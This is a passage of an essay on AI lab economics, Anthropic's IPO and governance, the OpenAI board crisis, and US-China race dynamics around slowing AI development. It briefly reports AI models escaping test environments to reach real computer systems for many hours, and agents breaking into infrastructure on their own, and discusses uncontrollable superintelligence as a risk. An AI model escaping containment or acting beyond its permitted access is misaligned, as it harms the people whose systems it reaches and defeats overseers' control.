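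According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the $417 billion equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. At October's run rate, it equals only about five years of revenue. The contracts the company has signed therefore look fairly manageable if its sales keep growing, but would be a very heavy burden if growth stopped.

Customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of a lab's costs are fixed. Anthropic warns that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. For example, suppose a lab with $60 billion in revenue and $50 billion in costs loses a quarter of its sales. If its costs are fixed, its $10 billion profit becomes a $5 billion loss, whereas it would still make $7.5 billion if its costs fell in proportion to sales.

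Growth is expected to come from better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, while prices for processing text with AI have fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, so a lab that stopped improving its models would soon have to sell an ordinary product at a falling price.

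But the 80% figure doesn't show how much a delay would cost. Some customers of a new Claude model switch from an older one, and many of them would keep paying for the older one if no new model came out. How many left would depend on what rivals released in the meantime. If every lab waited together, much of the loss would disappear.

A short pause wouldn't ruin Anthropic either. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November share sales brought the total to roughly $236 billion if its cash hadn't changed much in between. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. If Anthropic paid this in equal instalments, its cash could cover more than three and a half years of them without any revenue, though not salaries or other costs as well. The early payments will probably be larger than average,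 but Anthropic could clearly afford a delay of six weeks or even six months.

Some of the investors are also suppliers. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought smaller amounts. These companies sell chips, chip parts or cloud services, so they can profit from Anthropic's spending as well as its share price. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales and make demand look stronger than it is. Because of these ties, a slowdown at one lab would cost several of the world's largest companies both sales and the value of their investments.

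### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's public IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic's admission that taking precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that take fewer. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also disclosed its training delay, which it later announced publicly, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

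These warnings don't show how much the company would give up. Firms that sell shares list almost everything that could go wrong, partly because an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue if the problem occurs. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warnings do make it somewhat easier for the company to be cautious, because shareholders can't easily claim later that nobody told them about delays.

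The law gives directors of a listed company some room to put other concerns before profit, though people often say profit must come first. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and honestly, so even an ordinary company could delay a product it considered unsafe. Anthropic has extra room because it is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public good as well as profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the three interests Anthropic's directors must balance: the shareholders' money, the people the company's conduct materially affects, and its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

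This permits the directors to be careful but doesn't oblige them to give safety any particular weight. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over whether the directors have balanced the competing interests properly. People whom an Anthropic model might harm have no such right, even though the directors must consider their interests.

Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. It said it had already chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, in order to use the compute for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

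In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of these duties. In November the company priced them above its planned range, and Bloomberg reported demand for almost seven times the number of shares available. Investors may accept the cost of caution, or they may not expect it to be large, and the price is consistent with both explanations.

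### The day the shares rose

Amodei announced the delay on Monday 30 November, and Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to its market value. This rise alone is not enough to conclude that investors reward restraint.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that same day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation about strong November sales and reports of an upcoming announcement on encryption. The shares were already recovering from a slump, having risen 10.9% on the previous trading day, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*. finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) reported that they were up 7.8% at one point on Monday, so about half of the gain came at another time that day.

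Investors also knew part of the news. In October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month, though the January date and the fourteen-day wait before using new models in research were new. Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a share price's movement with its normal behaviour. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days and swung wildly on several of them, so there was no such baseline.

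Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as harmful. This goes slightly too far, because the shares might have risen 18% that day without the delay. The rise does count against the claim that investors will inevitably panic when a lab postpones a training run.

### OpenAI's board and the people who could leave

OpenAI once had a structure designed to keep profit from determining its decisions. A nonprofit controlled the company that took investors' money, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to the mission of building AI that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI capped investors' returns and told them it would be wise to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

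On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave almost no details. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire both men to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it too. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that customers that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 began looking for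 another supplier.

Within five days Altman was back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed, and the share sale later went ahead.

Nobody had challenged the directors' legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost because OpenAI's value lay mostly in its employees, and Microsoft had the money and compute to keep them working. If the board had held firm, the same people might have built the same models under an owner that no nonprofit controlled. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That may have been true in principle, but destroying the company wouldn't have ended the work.

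The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous project. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it for OpenAI and concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors testified at Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). The employees had money at stake, but they might have signed the same letter without it, out of loyalty to Altman and anger at his unexplained dismissal. If the directors had shown the employees clear evidence of danger, they might have kept more of their support.

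### Who could tell a lab to wait now

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also won some conditions. The directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee can stop a release. On paper these powers are strong, and more specific than those the board had in 2023, but they don't protect the directors if the staff threaten to leave again.

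Anthropic's founders knew about the weaknesses of OpenAI's structure when they designed their own. The members of their Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so its influence depends on the directors it picks. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

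The seven founders share a single special stock certificate that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. They keep this power as long as at least three of them, or their successors, remain. According to Mowshowitz, they can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The founders have much more freedom to slow down than most chief executives of listed companies. Ordinary shareholders can't vote them out for delaying a model, and the strategic investors' shares generally carry no votes. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb examines five possible checks on a listed lab and considers four of them used up or never effective. That may be a fair assessment of checks from outside the company, but the seven founders could still agree among themselves to wait.

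The structure helps much less if the founders want to go faster and the trust disagrees. The directors the trust elected could try to replace Amodei, but he and his co-founders would have more than half the ordinary votes, probably much of the staff's loyalty, and two large shareholders, Amazon and Google, that also build AI. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the trust's design, told TheWrap in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

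The founders are also large shareholders. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the November offer price, and the others each held nearly as many. They have pledged 80% of their stakes to charity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price. But the remaining fifth of Amodei's stake would still be worth about $4 billion, and a higher share price would also give the founders more to donate.

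Legal scholars make a respectable argument against giving a mission's guardians too much power, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper described by Fortune. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars warn that such guardians can hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. OpenAI's board came close to this in 2023, when its attempt to control the company nearly drove the staff to Microsoft.

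### How money becomes political weight

A large industry can influence politics without donating anything. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials listen to business because they need it to invest. If companies invest less, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates how much the economy depended on AI, because the category includes other technology and because, without the AI boom, cheaper credit and electricity would have helped other industries grow.

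The stock market gives savers a stake as well. Anthropic became one of the world's ten largest listed companies on its first day of trading. It has joined the MSCI indexes, so people with ordinary index funds may own some of it without having chosen to. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI turns out less profitable than investors hope: lower share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives.

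This gives politicians a reason to avoid anything that investors might take as a sign that the boom is ending. Slower training wouldn't necessarily end it, since most existing data centres could earn money by running models that customers already use. But share prices depend on the growth that investors expect from future models, so they could fall long before any data centre went unused.

AI companies and their backers also pay for political campaigns. Leading the Future, a campaign fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from supporters including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It campaigns for a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public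 First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

AI companies lobby for different things, and a company that asks for regulation may also try to narrow it. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. As Tech Trenches describes it, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI, though a member of Anthropic's policy staff soon said the company would revise that part.

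Amodei asked for more in his November essay, including an agency that could block dangerous models and a federal law that would let states go further. Tech Trenches suspects the draft shows what Anthropic really wants. The company may instead have changed its position after the criticism, or asked Congress for what it thought could pass.

Neither the donations nor the fear of a crash has ruled out tighter regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that before the listing, some investors worried about growing public hostility to AI and a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. Their worries suggest that the industry has not completely captured the government.

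### Is the prize too large for restraint?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Amodei's January 2026 warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to restrain it at all. He expected AI to earn trillions of dollars a year and thought this would tempt the leaders of AI companies to play down its risks.

Investors competed for shares in a company that had told them its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Labs signed contracts that assume years of growth, and campaign funds attacked legislators who wanted stricter rules. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

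Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. California passed a frontier AI safety law in 2025, which Anthropic endorsed, and labs have postponed products that would have earned money. These restraints cost little compared with the prize, so a government might still be unable to impose an expensive one. But they show that the difficulty of restraint depends on its cost as well as on the size of the prize.

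The total value of AI doesn't settle whether people with money in it should oppose a slowdown, because that also depends on who stands to gain and who could lose. A company that hopes to win a fortune from its rivals has a reason to hurry. The benefits that everybody hopes for, such as new medicines, are also a reason to avoid an accident. An investor with shares in several labs and an ordinary retirement fund loses little if all the labs take a year longer, but could lose everything in a catastrophe. People with a concentrated stake in one lab or its suppliers have the strongest reason to oppose a slowdown, and they are also the most likely to lobby.

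### How investors could force a slowdown

The same dependence on investors could stop a lab that wanted to continue. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs doesn't expect Anthropic to generate more cash in a year than it spends until 2030. The company's bonds are rated just below investment grade. Six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, they fell as low as $73.85, well under the offer price. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had already dropped more than 11% between early October and the listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, partly to see how investors receive Anthropic's shares.

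A funding collapse would hit the next generation of models hardest, because a lab has to pay for a training run long before customers pay for the result. AI research has lost its funding before. The British government cut its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and commercial investment dried up in the late 1980s. Unlike most of those earlier projects, today's labs have paying customers, so revenue would probably keep some of the work going.

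A crash would also be a bad way to slow AI development. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told investors it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety work whose returns are unclear. A company short of cash might cut the safety work first or release a model sooner. The chips would still exist, and others could buy them cheaply and use them. If Hughes was right, the engineers would look for another sponsor, as IG Farben did.

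Legal liability could slow the labs more selectively, by making them pay more for the harm their models cause. OpenAI already faces several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. No lab could pay for a global catastrophe, but a listed company worth more than $1 trillion has far more to lose than a start-up, so the threat of damages may make it more careful about smaller disasters. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any lab could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives each lab's shareholders a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

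Securities law, which Congress wrote to protect investors, has already had a modest effect of this kind. A company that hides a serious risk from its investors can face lawsuits and penalties. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed for the first time safety failures in which four of its models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

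## How rivalry between the United States and China bears on stopping

American courts and regulators can make American labs more careful, but they have almost no power over labs in China. For this reason, some people who accept that AI is dangerous still think it would be too risky for the United States to slow down.

### The case against slowing alone

The argument has four steps:

1. A country with much better AI than its rivals would gain great military and economic power.
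2. That power could last, because the leader could use its AI to build still better AI, and the others might never catch up.
3. If the United States slowed down alone, China would keep going and take the lead.
4. So by slowing alone, the United States would hand lasting power to an authoritarian government.

The second step matters most. A country that falls behind in cars can buy foreign ones and catch up later, but it might never get the chance to catch up in superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some strategists' fear that very advanced AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat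 such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

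Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he thinks the American lead gives the United States time to slow down. In his September essay, he says democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them if they slow down more than that. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible before slowing down.

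### What China's government and labs say they want

TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

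This is partly propaganda, but Amodei's plan does include tighter controls on the chips China can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as an offer that lets American labs choose their own speed while China accepts a permanent disadvantage.

Officially, China wants shared development of AI. In November a reporter asked another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). In July, President Xi Jinping had committed China to open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai. Neither his commitment nor Mao's remarks included a promise to slow down. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* raises the question of whether Xi's commitment will hold once Chinese models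 become dangerous enough.

The leaders of Chinese labs are more openly competitive. In June, Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from copying other companies' models. One reason, according to Chinese media cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. So at least some of these companies would like to lead, although they mostly follow.

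The Chinese government has also slowed its own labs before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules on generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Most of the testing the rules require checks for political and social content, not catastrophic risks. But the episode is evidence against the idea that Beijing would never delay a model, and it left regulators with staff and procedures they could use again.

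### How far behind Chinese labs are

The third step of the argument assumes that Chinese labs would maintain their pace if American labs slowed down. A December 2026 analysis of this assumption in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead, even without an agreement.

The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, counting from public release. The true gap is probably larger, because American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The analysis therefore adds about two months.

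China would probably be further behind if it had no American work to follow. ChinaTalk calls the many ways in which Chinese labs benefit from coming second "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. The best known is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Labs that wait can also use methods that others have already proved, rent American chips, or buy training data for a fraction of its original price, and spies can steal what the labs can't get in these ways.

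The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch observes, which gives the estimate some support, but IFP had little evidence on distillation to work from. ChinaTalk thinks the other kinds of drafting reduce the lead a bit more, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting.

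Another possible explanation for the missing six months is that Chinese labs get more out of each chip. If so, they owe less to American work and wouldn't slow down much if it stopped. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation, arguing that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so should find efficient methods at least as quickly, and that China's best ideas spread to American labs too. That seems right in general, but how much Chinese labs would slow down depends on whether they gain more from their own efficiency or from American work, and nobody has measured the two separately.

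### What a slowdown would do to the gap

These figures allow a rough calculation of what would happen if American labs stopped completely and Chinese labs kept growing their compute as before. The Chinese labs could match existing American models in about seven months by copying them. They would then have nobody to follow, so they would overtake the Americans only about 13 months after the stop. If American labs instead halved their rate of progress, Chinese labs would need about 26 months to overtake them. But if Chinese labs owe their position to efficiency rather than to following American labs, they would need only about seven months if American labs stopped and 14 if American labs slowed to half speed.

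A limit on compute would cost less than it seems to, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, then each halving of that advantage costs 3.25 months. How much lead survives depends on whether drafting always wins back half of the gap or always wins back 6.5 months:

| Compute American labs go on using | Lead if China couldn't follow | Lead if following wins back half | Lead if following wins back 6.5 months |
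|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That holds if American compute is cut once and both countries' compute then grows at the same rate. If American labs froze their compute while China's kept growing, they would lose another 3.25 months each time China's compute doubled. A ban on using AI to automate research is harder to assess. If automated research speeds up progress as much as some labs expect, a country that gave it up could lose ground very quickly to one that didn't.

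If American labs instead kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even grow. The delay would cost American labs some income, but their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese models. The author acknowledges, however, that such a delay isn't pacing.

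The result also assumes that Chinese labs learn mainly from released models. If they learn more from stolen files or research gossip, delaying releases would hold them back less. Labs may also soon close off distillation without delaying releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But companies in China resell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Anyone who uses a model for programming can also still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, which are useful for training.

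If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down for about twice as long as the seven-month gap suggests. That would be enough time for longer testing or a pause of several months. But people like Lifland think making AI safe will take many years, and a slowdown that long would still need China's agreement.

### Chips as a way to buy time

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. Chinese labs had been using data centres in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a small cluster of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators that already serve Chinese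 companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it can use for the most advanced models. IFP puts the overall share at nearly a quarter and estimates that smuggled chips provide another fifth. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could add six months to the American lead in compute. The lead in capability might grow by less, because losing a third of its best compute would set China back by about two months, according to the rule of thumb in the table.

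Chinese companies expect delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027 (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). A person familiar with Moonshot said that if the company lost all its foreign compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president has told analysts that training will slow.

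These effects may not last. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips could fill part of the gap by 2027, and the controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Enforcement is also uncertain. A week after the rule came out, Trump got Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned during a scandal, still unresolved, over the diversion of chips to China.

Even if the controls work, the United States might not use the extra time to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who favoured a bigger lead how big it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people who fear China will always find another measure on which it seems to be winning. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of little use for AI without advanced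 chips. People also worry about researchers returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

It is sensible for the officials to want some margin for error, because tests of AI models are imprecise and China's DeepSeek surprised almost everyone in early 2025. But a government that wants a bigger lead before it slows down should be able to say how big, because otherwise the goal of getting further ahead is just a reason to keep going.

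### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. If both countries hear that the winner will take everything, each has a reason to cut corners and treat the other's research as a threat, which makes the race real. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese drive to build superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials were using the idea of one to oppose regulation.

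A good deal of evidence supports this. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policy aims for a self-sufficient chip industry, lower costs and greater efficiency, with particular strength in robots and other physical uses of AI. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind on models while winning on applications, and suggested that a government that believed in superintelligence would worry more about the gap. Even DeepSeek might not be building language models without American competition. According to a source who spoke to AI Under Heaven, the company had been considering air taxis and nuclear fusion until ChatGPT changed its chief executive's mind.

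Intentions can change much faster than the capacity to act on them. If China isn't racing to superintelligence, the reason may be that it doesn't expect to win, and an American pause could change that expectation. A country can also become dangerous without racing. If Chinese labs follow six months behind for purely commercial reasons, they will still reach every dangerous capability six months later, and many of them will release their models for anyone to download.

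This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the problem is only rhetorical, but it is an odd reason to go faster. If about half of Chinese labs' progress relative to the United States comes from American work, then each American advance also helps China reach the same point sooner. Racing would keep American labs ahead, but both countries would reach superintelligence sooner.

### What the winner would win

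Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more fundamental objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that racing is self-defeating if, as the racers assume, superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. A country about to lose the race would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader. Racers also have little time to work out how to control what they are building, so the winner may build a superintelligence that nobody can control. If the winner does control it, the few people in charge will have enough power to threaten democracy at home. In their view, the two countries would be better off cooperating, and each should prefer to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same.

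Rendall and colleagues explain how war could be a serious danger even if no one wants it. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead. Fear of a sudden breakthrough, even if mistaken, could make both quick to attack in a crisis. Governments might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, because people would be too slow. If Fearon is right that countermeasures would work, a first strike becomes less tempting, but so does the race itself, because the winner would gain much less.

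Someone who favours racing can answer that this shows only that a race is worse than an agreement. It doesn't show that one country should stop while the other continues. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming anyway, the United States gains nothing by letting China build it. A better version of this answer, close to Amodei's plan, is that the leader should race to get well ahead and then slow down for the last, most dangerous part.

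The plan could work, but only if the leader recognises the dangerous level before reaching it and then uses its lead to work on safety. Qian doubts the leader would ever feel ready to do that. The claim that superintelligence is coming anyway is also weaker for the country in front. As long as the United States is ahead, it will probably reach the dangerous level first, and slowing down by less than its lead would not let China get there before it.

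### The talks since September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's text of the agreement used "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese version had "AI". The two texts were otherwise almost the same, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

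A channel of this kind could prevent a disaster. If an American lab's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's did elsewhere that summer, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that China wasn't under attack. But one investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the governments still have to settle what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Before the November meetings, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

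Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this agreement in a written statement. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two sides had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

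Nothing the two countries have announced would limit what a lab may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. He also thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident of the American lead. If so, a larger lead may make Washington more willing to negotiate, which is a point in favour of Amodei's strategy. But the chip controls that widen the lead also anger China. Its foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule on rented chips, which the US Commerce Department issued three days before the leaders met.

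## Why the field moves on when one developer stops

Suppose one of the leading labs stopped training models tomorrow and its American and Chinese rivals carried on. They would still have their own chips and staff, and much of what the lab had discovered. Its absence would matter only as far as it slowed them down, and there are several reasons to doubt it would slow them much.

### The same model gets cheaper to build

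Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, for example by choosing better data or changing the model's design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold each year. If it triples every year, a training run that needs 100 units of compute today will need about 33 in a year and 11 in two. If it improves sixfold, the run will need about 17 in a year and 3 in two.

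A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore repeat the leader's run after about 25 months at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate, without adding any compute. If its compute also doubled every year, the wait would fall to about 15 or 11 months, respectively.

These rates are much less certain than they look. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Two studies put the rate at about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, estimates sixfold by its main method and twentyfold by another. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a still higher rate for reductions in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and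 fiftyfold. On that range, the 100-unit run would need between 2 and 50 units a year later.

Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so researchers have few data points, and one unusual pair of models can produce an absurd estimate of how fast efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 244 million in a year.

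A more important problem is that part of the improvement depends on using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM. In runs thirty times larger, it needed about a twenty-sixth, and if the trend continued to the size of recent large models, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. That estimate extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it could be badly wrong. But if the pattern holds, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ones that became more effective as labs bought more chips.

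Better data probably explains much of the rest, and some of the best data comes from larger models that other developers have already paid to train. So the threefold or sixfold rate depends partly on the leaders continuing their work. If one lab stopped, its rivals would still supply the larger runs and the data, but if all the leaders stopped, I'd expect smaller developers to get cheaper models more slowly than these estimates suggest.

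### How methods and abilities spread

A lab that stops can't take back what others have learned from it. Researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies and publish papers. Outsiders can also reconstruct a method from incomplete public information. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs built their own within months. Just knowing that something works can persuade a rival to put its best people on it.

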